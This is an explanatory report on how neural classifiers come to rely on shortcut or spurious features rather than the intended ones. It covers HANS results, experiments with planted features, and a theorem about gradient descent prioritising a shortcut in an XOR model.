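# Which features neural classifiers use to define a category

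## What it means for a classifier to define a category by a feature

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cow" or "no cow" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail. Many classifiers today are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network to recognize cows without giving it a definition of a cow. They collect example pictures, attach to each the label that people think is right, and adjust the weights until the outputs match the labels. The trained network's outputs depend on some property of the pictures, and that property is in effect its definition of a cow. It may differ from the property the labellers had in mind.

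The adjustment works like this. For an input x, a network f with weights θ outputs a probability for each label. A loss function ℓ turns that output and the right label y into a penalty. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Training looks for weights that make the average penalty over all N examples small:

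L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Training uses gradient descent to find weights that lower the loss L. For every weight, it computes whether a small increase would raise or lower L. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the outputs and labels, so two networks that give the same outputs have the same loss even if they compute those outputs in different ways.

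In this report, a feature is any property that can be computed from the input, such as the colour of a patch or the outline of an object. Psychologists call it an attribute or a cue. A category definition is the feature or combination of features that actually determines which label a classifier gives.

### Why the examples fit several definitions

Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, half show a cow on grass and half show camels on sand. The rule "the animal has a cow's outline" labels all 1,000 correctly, and so does the rule "the lower half of the picture is green".

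If a cow's outline and grass always appear together in the training photographs, the data underdetermine the category "cow", because four rules based on these features fit perfectly. Two yes/no features can combine in four ways, but the photographs show only two: both features present and both absent. A rule can classify each of the other two combinations, a cow on sand and grass without a cow, either way. The four rules are therefore outline, grass, both together, and either one. With k features that always agree in the data, 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit perfectly, so a third such feature raises the number to 64. More photographs of the same kind would not lower it.

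The standard test doesn't distinguish the four rules either. Before training, engineers set aside a random part of the photographs as a test set, but the cows in those photographs stand on grass too, so all four rules score 100%. Distinguishing them requires a photograph such as one of a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gathered many scattered failures of this type under one name, describes networks that misclassify cows on beaches and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

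Geirhos and colleagues also trained a plain three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could separate the two: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned position. Geirhos and colleagues describe decision rules as nested sets. Some possible rules fit the training data, some of those also fit a test set drawn in the same way, and fewer still keep working when the data change in ways that people consider irrelevant.

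The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version by some of the same authors, concludes that there is "no reason to expect" a network to prefer shape over location. This is right about the data but too strong about networks, because something did break the tie. The 2020 article itself notes that a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same small filters at every position of an image. Whatever breaks such ties is called inductive bias, which Geirhos and colleagues trace to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure.

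### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

The core feature is the one that people intended the label to stand for. A spurious feature goes with the label in the training data but not by virtue of what the label means, so the link can break elsewhere. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a model adopts because it is easy to extract. (Geirhos and colleagues use the word for the whole decision rule; here it means the feature.)

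Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task the classifier is meant to solve. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation between a label and an input feature as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended. The definition does not depend on the correlation's strength, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The lake behind a bird is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird, but relevant if the task is to classify the habitat, in which case the bird's own features are spurious. The photographs and correlations are the same for both tasks.

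Without a judgement about which features belong to the category, a statistical test can flag relevant features as spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) present *UNMASK*, a program that searches text datasets for shortcuts, and formally define as spurious any attribute that shifts the probability of a label. On each of two film review datasets, their statistical filter flags ten word features, which are most naturally read as words of praise and complaint. They note that such words correlate with the label because the words are what the task measures.

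Spurious correlations have two origins, according to the same survey. Some exist in the world, as waterbirds do spend their time near water. Others come from the way people collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature. The most famous example of the second kind is the tank detector. As the story goes, researchers trained a network to spot tanks in photographs, and it did well on pictures they had held back but failed in use. The tank pictures came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, looked for the story's origin and found many contradictory versions but no original report. He considers it an urban legend that may have grown out of a question someone raised about early image-recognition work in the 1960s. Geirhos and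 colleagues also call it the "tank legend". Their own favourite story, about laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart but were smelling the paint, is somewhat better sourced, though it rests on a personal communication.

Training can produce a classifier that relies on the grass even though the cow's outline is also available. If 25 of the 500 cows in the example stood on sand and 25 of the 500 camels stood on grass, grass would have a predictivity of 95% and the outline 100%. Predictivity is how often a feature alone gives the right label in the training data. A rule based on grass would still have high average accuracy, but it would mislabel every cow on sand. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where a model does worst, would be 0%.

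The animal's outline now predicts the label better than grass does, but a network may still rely on grass because features also differ in availability, which is how easily a given model can extract them. Detecting a patch of green takes less computation than recognising an animal's outline from any angle. Trained networks tend to fit the data with simple functions of the input, which researchers call simplicity bias. The 50 exceptions need not prevent a network from relying on grass, since a large network can memorise them one by one, as *Navigating Shortcuts* notes.

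### Three questions about one feature

There are three separate questions about a feature: whether it predicts the label, whether the network represents it, and whether the network's outputs rely on it. People often treat the answer to one as the answer to another, but the answers can differ.

Researchers can measure how well a feature predicts a category by counting how often the two occur together in the data, without using a network. To test whether a network represents the feature, they usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute. If the probe can recover the feature, the activations contain that information, whether or not the network's output depends on it.

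A model's reliance on a feature is how much its outputs change when someone changes or removes that feature. Feature attribution methods are meant to measure something similar. They score each part of a single input, such as a pixel or a word, by its contribution to one output. A person still has to work out which feature the high-scoring parts contain.

Natural language inference provides a clear case of a feature that predicts a label without the classifier relying on it. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The standard training set, MNLI, holds about 393,000 pairs that crowdworkers helped to write. Ravuru and Srivastava found that the odds of "contradiction" in MNLI are ten times as high when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis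 contains "never" or "no". They then had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove a given pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. They counted a statistically significant fall of more than three percentage points as reliance.

BERT (a language model from 2018) relied on nine of ten predictive patterns, and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more pretraining, relied on six. Neither relied on the always/never pattern, possibly because it occurs in under 1% of the training examples. The measurements are somewhat imprecise. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 rewrites had kept the right label. A rewrite also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper bound for each pattern.

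### Single-feature tests and conflict tests

A single-feature test keeps one feature of the input and removes the rest, as with a photograph of grass and no animal. In language inference, the classic version deletes the premise, so a model cannot judge whether the hypothesis follows from it. Models that see only the hypothesis still do far better than chance on the standard datasets, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen note in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). The wording of the hypothesis is therefore enough to predict many labels, but this test does not show whether a model that sees both sentences relies on that wording.

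A milder variant removes only one class of words. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all nouns from MNLI pairs and found that GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance (an accuracy of roughly 60%), DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because the remaining verbs and negations also carry meaning.

A conflict test uses inputs on which two features that agreed in training point to different labels, such as the cow on the beach. McCoy and colleagues built a large conflict test for language, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), based on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. By their count, MNLI has 2,158 training pairs that support the rule "if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, answer entailment" and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, so a model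 could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

Consider the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Overlap and meaning both lead to "entailment". Now let the judge do the paying in the premise. The overlap is the same as before, and the hypothesis no longer follows. HANS contains 30,000 pairs from templates, half entailed and half not, for three versions of the rule:

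- Lexical overlap: all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, in any order.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not imply it.
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, like "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

McCoy and colleagues picked nouns that could plausibly do or suffer any of the actions, so that a model could not get by on which event sounds likelier. The logic is then simple. As *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) spells out, a model that systematically follows one of these rules should score 100% on the entailed pairs and 0% on the others, where guessing gives 50%. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI came close to that in 2019 (accuracy in per cent):

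| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, entailed | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (receives a parse tree) | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

People do not fail in this way. Ninety-five online workers got 76% of a sample right, with similar accuracy on entailed pairs (75%) and the other pairs (77%). Three linguists got 97% right.

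BERT scored 0% on examples that simply swapped subject and object. But earlier work had found that the same pretrained model handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues think the brief further training on MNLI is unlikely to have erased this ability. If they are right, BERT still represented the distinction but did not rely on it for its outputs. This inference is reasonable, but it combines two separate experiments.

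Every sentence pair in HANS has high word overlap, so the scores alone cannot show whether a model uses overlap or answers "entailment" to any short, stilted pair. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the behaviour is consistent with the heuristics. Ravuru and Srivastava's rewriting experiments provide much of the missing evidence for BERT, showing that three of the nine patterns it relied on are forms of word overlap.

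To test whether the training set or the networks were at fault, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and trained again. BERT now scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, so it had been able to define entailment differently, but little in MNLI required it to. Part of the gain came from learning templates, however. When the added pairs included non-entailed passive sentences but no entailed ones, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right. Training on MNLI alone can also produce different definitions. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared BERT models with similar MNLI scores and found that their accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. As in the cow example, the usual test set barely distinguished models that used different definitions.

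The 2019 scores are out of date, but the heuristics persist. In Ravuru and Srivastava's runs, BERT trained on MNLI still gets only 52.4% on HANS overall, and RoBERTa gets 74.5%. Large language models, which can do the task from instructions without task-specific training, vary widely. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 scored 100%, 73.5% and 80% on the non-entailed pairs for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent, while Llama-2-Chat-13B scored 42%, 6% and 1%. Both models date from 2023, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. Small models can still do badly. Gemma 3 1B scores 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

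Results conflict on whether adding a few solved examples to the prompt helps. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models do poorly on HANS without examples and far better with even one. It also found almost no HANS material in the training data it checked. Yuan and colleagues found that examples hurt several models. GPT-3.5's score on the non-entailed overlap pairs fell from 84% to 39% with three examples, although the smallest Llama-2 model improved.

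The two groups tested different kinds of model, which may explain some of this, but the source of the examples probably matters more. Yuan and colleagues took theirs from MNLI, where overlap is correlated with entailment, whereas Madaan and colleagues seem to have drawn theirs from the benchmark under test, where overlap doesn't predict the answer. If that is the explanation, the examples in a prompt act as a very small training set, and they fit more than one definition of the category, just as a large training set does.

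## Which of two planted features a network uses

With a dataset like MNLI, researchers must search for the features that predict the labels, and they can miss some. Several groups avoid this problem by building their own datasets. They plant two or more features in each input, decide how often each feature agrees with the label, and train networks on the data. A conflict test can then show which planted feature a network uses.

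### When every feature predicts the label perfectly

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In one training set each shape had its own colour (every triangle was red, for example), so a network could learn the labels from either feature. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, then fitted linear probes to the upper layers using images in which shape and colour varied independently. The probes recovered colour much better than shape. When shape was paired with texture instead, the probes recovered shape better than texture.

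The same order was present before training. An untrained network has random weights, but its layers still preserve a good deal of information about the image. A linear probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, shape less well and texture least well. Training widened the gap, and in some layers of AlexNet shape became harder to read than before training, even though shape predicted every label.

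Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, directly measured what a network relies on, which probes do not show. They joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection and a colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of ten kinds of object, into one image. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. After training a network on 50,000 such pairs, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that this half no longer carried information about the label. A drop in accuracy to 50% means the network relied on the replaced half alone, and no change means it ignored that half.

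Four image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) relied on the digit alone. Pairing the digits with random photographs did not change the networks' accuracy and barely changed their raw output scores, so they were just as confident when the photograph contradicted the digit. GoogLeNet could learn the photographs, reaching 95.4% when trained on them alone. The photographs are harder than the digits for a linear classifier, which gets 68.9% on the photographs and 99.9% on the digits.

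The result is unusually clear, partly because the images are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had demonstrated such extreme bias on semi-synthetic data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. The boundary between two features is obvious in a pasted image but much less so in an ordinary photograph of a truck.

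Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ranked several features at once using a design they called WCST-ML, after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Every feature has the same number of values, say three colours, three shapes and three sizes. In the training set, the first colour appears only with the first shape and first size, the second colour only with the second shape and second size, and so on. The test set contains all combinations. The label a network gives to a small blue triangle, with the first size, second shape and third colour, indicates which feature the network follows.

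Scimeca and colleagues scored each network once per feature, by how often its answers agreed with that feature over all combinations. A network that always follows colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other feature, because a third of the objects of any colour happen to have the matching shape or size. On simple drawn shapes, all three kinds of network they tried scored close to 100% for colour. The plain fully connected network and the Vision Transformer used only colour, while a small ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. When they left colour out of the design, size became the dominant feature.

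Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. For all three kinds of network, predictions matched ethnicity most often, then gender, then age. A classifier meant to judge age could therefore sort faces by ethnicity if its training set contained mostly older people from one ethnic group and younger people from another. They suggest that the networks used skin colour, as they had used colour in the drawings. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary skin colour separately from other facial traits. None of the three labels fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on matching combinations, so the networks probably also used a feature of the photographs that nobody had labelled.

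Networks can learn the neglected features. Scimeca and colleagues trained ResNet20 on all combinations, labelled by a single feature such as shape. They then moved the weights a random distance and resumed training on only the matching combinations. The further they had moved the weights, the more the network came to rely on colour. Networks first trained to use colour still used it after large moves. A shape-based definition fits the training data, but gradient descent reaches it from far fewer starting points than a colour-based one.

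### When the easier feature predicts less well

In the experiments so far, either feature alone was enough for a perfect score on the training data, so a network lost no accuracy there by using the easy one. Hermann and Lampinen also tested a case where using the easy feature could lower training accuracy. Their inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature. The other feature was the XOR of two digits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and a network needs a hidden layer to compute it. The XOR feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and they varied the easy feature's predictivity between 0.5 and 1.

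Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on data with two features that erred independently of each other. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the XOR feature was right in about 69% of the cases where the two disagreed (0.9 × 0.2 against 0.1 × 0.8), so always following the XOR feature was the best policy. They then tested the network on data in which only one of the features still predicted the label. The network had learned XOR when the easy feature was nearly useless in training, but at 80% it already relied more on the easy feature. The training set had only 256 examples, and a larger one might have moved the point at which the network switched.

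Shah and colleagues found a more extreme case with more data. One input coordinate predicted the label 95% of the time with a single threshold. Each of the others predicted it perfectly, but placed the two classes in seven alternating bands. Fully connected networks of six sizes relied only on the first coordinate and scored about 95% on test data. Without that coordinate, the same networks learned the bands and scored 100%. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not help. Relying on the simpler coordinate lowered accuracy even on the ordinary test set, where shortcuts usually do no harm.

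Predictivity alone cannot account for these results, so availability must matter too. That explanation would be circular if the only evidence that a feature is available were that a network used it, so the three studies measure ease of extraction separately. Hermann and Lampinen probe untrained networks, as described above. Shah and colleagues count the linear pieces that a classifier needs, which is one for the noisy coordinate and six for a coordinate with seven bands. Scimeca and colleagues look for the smallest ResNet that can learn a feature when that feature alone determines the labels. For the drawn shapes, the network needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were too few for orientation. Their ResNet had picked up the features in the same order.

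### Setting predictivity and availability separately

A digit and a photograph differ in many ways, so such pairs cannot show how much extra availability makes up for a given loss of predictivity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built a dataset in which they could adjust availability and predictivity separately. Every example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, the more predictive "core" feature z_c and the more available "shortcut" feature z_s. Within each class, the two numbers follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with variance 1, means yμ_c and yμ_s, and correlation σ.

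The sign of each number is a guess at the label. Its predictivity is ρ = Φ(μ), where Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. A core predictivity of 0.90 therefore requires μ_c ≈ 1.28, and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 requires μ_s ≈ 1.04. For data of this kind, statisticians know the optimal classifier: it adds the two numbers with fixed weights and answers +1 if the sum is positive. With σ = 0.6, the weights are in the proportion

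core: μ_c − σμ_s = 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 ≈ 0.66

shortcut: μ_s − σμ_c = 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 ≈ 0.27

Each subtraction discounts the information that one feature repeats from the other. The optimal classifier therefore gives the shortcut some weight, but this raises accuracy only from 90% with the core feature alone to about 90.7%. If the shortcut's predictivity were about 0.78, its optimal weight would be zero.

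The network never receives z_c and z_s themselves. Its input x is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_c u_c z_c + α_s u_s z_s

where u_c and u_s are fixed random directions. The factors α_c and α_s set the first form of availability, amplification. If α_s/α_c is 64, the shortcut's part of the input is 64 times as large. This adds no information, because a classifier can cancel it by giving the core direction about 160 times the weight of the shortcut direction. The optimal classifier does exactly that, and its decisions stay the same. The second form of availability is nesting. Before adding the two parts together, Hermann and colleagues can pass one of them through a number of random nonlinear layers, which the trained network then has to undo.

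To measure reliance, they test the trained network on a grid of 900 points that covers all combinations of z_s and z_c evenly. On half of the points the two features point to different labels. The score is

reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷ_i sign(z_s,i)| − |Σ ŷ_i sign(z_c,i)| )

where n is the number of points and ŷ_i is the network's answer, coded as 1 or 0. A network that follows only the shortcut scores +1, one that follows only the core feature scores −1, and one that draws on both equally scores 0. Because some reliance on the shortcut is optimal, Hermann and colleagues count only the excess:

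shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

In the worked example, the optimal classifier has a reliance of about −0.7, so a network that used both features equally would have a shortcut bias of about 0.7. A network with a smaller positive bias would overuse the shortcut but still rely mainly on the core feature.

Hermann and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 and the shortcut amplified 64 times, the weights of 0.66 and 0.27 were still optimal, but the trained networks relied on the shortcut more than those weights would. With enough amplification, they could rely more on a less predictive shortcut than on the core feature. The pattern also held for correlations of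 0.4 and 0.8.

When both features had the same amplitude, networks also relied too much on the less deeply nested one. In the amplification experiments, neither feature was nested, and a single linear piece was enough for each. The two were therefore equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure, so availability must depend on more than simplicity in that sense.

### Depth, nonlinearity and size in pixels

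The bias also depends on the network. Between layers, a network applies an activation function to each intermediate number. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without such a function, a stack of layers is equivalent to a single linear formula. Hermann and colleagues found that purely linear networks had relatively little shortcut bias, and that a single hidden layer with ReLU or tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, was enough to produce the bias. Their mathematical analysis of networks with one hidden layer is consistent with this. Adding layers increased the bias further on the data with 64-fold amplification.

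Enlarging a feature in an image is one way to amplify it. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut, and the square's colour encoded the core feature. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network. When the two features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the shortcut grew as they enlarged the circle, up to five times its original area. With a circle four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when it was the less predictive feature. This may be one reason classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

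Hermann and colleagues' evidence from real photographs is less direct. They trained ResNet-18 to predict which celebrity portraits were labelled "attractive", and varied how often the people in those portraits were smiling. Smiling affected the network's answers more than its predictivity justified, and they concluded that it was the more available feature. They had not measured its availability in any other way, so the explanation is circular here. The synthetic experiments make it credible, but they don't replace an independent measurement of availability.

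### Changing the activation function

If almost every network prefers the easy feature, the preference might come from training itself. Shah and colleagues tried two common ways to make networks more robust: combining several independently trained networks, and training on deliberately perturbed inputs. With either method, the networks still ignored all the complex features in the data.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the activation function instead. They used a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph images, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. A small fully connected network with ReLU learned only the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. They then replaced ReLU with an adjustable curve made of short straight segments. An inner loop trained a network with the curve held fixed. An outer loop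 adjusted the curve so that newly trained networks would do better on separate validation images in which only one half was informative. They ran this procedure twice, once with the photograph as the informative half and once with the digit.

Each of the two curves shifted networks towards the half for which Teney and colleagues had tuned it, even though the training images were still ambiguous and gradient descent still set the weights. They conclude that the bias reflects how well the network's design suits each feature, and is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent. Hermann and colleagues had called shortcut bias "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures", but their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, so it does not rule out another activation function shifting the preference. Replacing ReLU does not always remove the bias, though, since tanh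 networks had it too.

The remedy is also limited. Even with the curve tuned for photographs, the networks were less accurate on them than a network trained on unambiguous photographs, and with enough further training they went back to relying mainly on the simple features. Teney and colleagues tested only small networks. On ordinary image classification without a planted shortcut, their learned curves hardly improved on ReLU, so the usual bias toward simple features seems to suit such tasks.

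In principle, then, a network need not prefer the easy feature, but Teney and colleagues had to choose another preference to replace that one. To tune a curve for photographs, they needed validation images in which the photograph predicted the label and the digit did not. The ambiguous training set contains no such images, and anyone who has them already knows which feature is the shortcut.

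## Why training finds a shortcut first in the XOR problem

Experiments with planted features show which feature a network ends up using, but not how gradient descent gets there. That is easier to study on a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the training of a small network on such a problem from start to finish. As in Hermann and Lampinen's bit strings, the core feature is the XOR of two bits, and the spurious feature is much easier to extract.

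### The inputs and the network

Each input is a list of d bits, written as +1 or −1. The label y is +1 if the first two bits differ and −1 if they are the same, so y = −x₁x₂. The third bit equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, and the other d − 3 bits are random. With λ = 0.1, the first three bits occur in these proportions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Share with x₃ = +1 | Share with x₃ = −1 |
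|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 2.5% | 22.5% |

Half of the examples with x₁ = +1 have the label +1 and half have −1, so the first bit alone predicts the label no better than chance. The same is true of the second bit, but the two together predict the label perfectly. The third bit alone is right 90% of the time, since it agrees with the label in the majority examples and disagrees with it in the minority examples.

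The network has one hidden layer of p units, or neurons:

f(x) = (1/p) Σ a_j max(0, w_j · x)

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input bits using its input weights w_j, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by its output weight a_j. The network predicts +1 if f(x) is positive. Four neurons are enough to classify every input correctly, because the label equals ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|) and two ReLU units can form each absolute value. Training starts from small random weights and uses a fresh batch of examples at every step, so the network cannot succeed by memorising exceptions.

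### Three phases of training

At the start, the network's output is close to zero for every input, so all examples count about equally in the weight updates. The push on a neuron's weight for bit x_i is then its output weight a times the average of y·x_i, with inputs that leave the neuron inactive counted as zero. For the third bit, y·x₃ is +1 in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and −1 in the rest. The neuron is active for about half of them, so the push is about a(½ − λ), or 0.4a when λ = 0.1.

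For the first bit, y·x₁ = −x₂, because x₁² = 1. This averages to zero unless the neuron is active more often for one value of x₂ than the other. A neuron therefore benefits from weighting the first bit only to the extent that it already depends on the second, and vice versa. With random weights on d bits, any single bit affects the neuron's activity only slightly, so the gradient on the XOR weights is smaller than the gradient on the third bit's weight by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 for 10,000 bits.

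In the first phase of training, each neuron's weight on the third bit comes to have the same sign as its output weight a. A neuron with a positive a raises f(x), so it lowers the loss if it is active when x₃ = +1, which requires a positive weight on the third bit. About half of the neurons start with the wrong sign. Training pushes their third-bit weights in the direction of a's sign until each one changes sign. The number of steps this takes is proportional to √(log d / d), so the phase takes fewer steps as the input length d grows.

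Then the shortcut grows exponentially, because the output weight and the third bit's weight each grow faster as the other gets larger. The XOR weights can also grow geometrically at this stage, and nothing is suppressing them yet, but they are behind because the initial push on them was much weaker. This phase lasts a number of steps proportional to log log d, which is below 3 even for a million bits. By the end of this phase, the network's answer matches the third bit on almost every input.

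The last phase takes up most of the training. Learning in this phase depends on the margin, y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right and large when the network is also confident. As the margin on the majority examples rises, those examples change the weights less, so the shortcut keeps growing but more and more slowly. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the possible growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially with the margin, so the shortcut now slows the learning of the core feature.

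### What the theorem establishes

Margalit Glasgow had already proved that a network of this kind learns XOR from about d examples, times a power of log d, when the data contain no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that with the third bit added, after essentially the same amount of training, the network almost certainly classifies nearly all majority examples correctly and nearly all minority examples wrongly. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples.

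The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, so minority examples must become rarer. This is a strong assumption because it removes much of the evidence against the shortcut, but only the proof for the last phase needs it. The analysis of sign alignment and exponential growth holds for any fixed λ below ½. The theorem also describes the network at one point in training and does not rule out the network learning XOR later. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one core feature and one shortcut.

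### The remaining error signal, worked by hand

A simpler calculation illustrates how the shortcut holds back the core feature, although it is not the proof. Take a model that uses only the third bit and outputs m·x₃. Its margin is m on the majority examples and −m on the minority, so its average cross-entropy loss is

(1 − λ) ln(1 + e^(−m)) + λ ln(1 + e^m)

Setting the slope to zero gives e^m = (1 − λ)/λ, so the model settles at

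m = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

For λ = 0.1 this is ln 9, or about 2.2. The model then assigns 90% probability to the label the third bit indicates, which is how often that bit is right.

With cross-entropy, an example pulls on the weights in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right label. At the start this error signal is 0.5 for every example. Once the model has settled, it is 0.1 for the majority examples and 0.9 for the minority ones. Weighted by their shares, each group contributes 0.09. For the third bit the two contributions have opposite signs and cancel, which is why m stops changing. A feature that is right in both groups, such as XOR, still receives their sum:

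(1 − λ)λ + λ(1 − λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) = 0.18

That is 36% of the original 0.5. For λ = 0.01 the sum is 0.0198, or 4%. A better shortcut leaves less of the error signal for everything else, but some remains whenever λ is above zero.

In the theorem's setting, λ is so small that the analysis ends before the shortcut reaches this resting point. With a fixed λ, the shortcut does reach it, and training can continue from there.

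### When the exceptions stay common

LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that a network can eventually learn XOR if λ stays constant. They simulated networks of ten neurons on inputs of 100 bits. At λ = 0.1, the XOR weights stayed small and the run followed the three phases. With larger values of λ, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps. In further runs with 50 neurons and a large λ, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some neurons still carried the shortcut and others carried XOR, with little overlap.

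They also solve an idealised version with a single neuron. Once the shortcut has settled, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

which is about 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and 0.09 for λ = 0.01. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it takes about 4.7 times as long to overtake the shortcut in the second case. The error signal differs by a factor of nine, but a stronger shortcut also comes with a larger output weight, which makes up for part of the loss. The idealised neuron carries both features at once, whereas the simulated networks divided them between neurons, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

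Qiu, Kuang and Goel found much of this pattern earlier in *Complexity Matters* (2024), using features whose difficulty they could adjust. Their main examples were parities, the products of several ±1 bits. XOR is a parity of two bits, up to its sign, and each additional bit makes a parity much harder for gradient descent to learn. In one experiment, the label was a parity of ten bits, and the network first learned a parity of four other bits that matched the label 90% of the time.

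Qiu and colleagues then measured how long networks took to learn the core feature as they varied the shortcut. Simpler shortcuts delayed it more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature delayed it somewhat. Strengthening the shortcut's correlation with the label had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which the delay increased sharply. But with unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues also derived the reduction of the gradient to 4λ(1 − λ) of its original size, which gives the 36% and 4% above. Their derivation assumes that one part of the network has already learned the shortcut and that the rest is still near zero, while LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem does not require this starting point.

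Networks do not always learn the shortcut before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues also tested staircase functions, which combine x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, so that learning a short product helps with the next longer one. Networks learned a shortcut and a core feature of this type at the same time. Such simultaneous learning defeats remedies such as Just Train Twice, which trains a model briefly, treats its mistakes as the minority examples, and gives them more weight in a second round. On the staircase data, the early mistakes matched the minority group poorly, and the extra weight did not raise worst-group accuracy.

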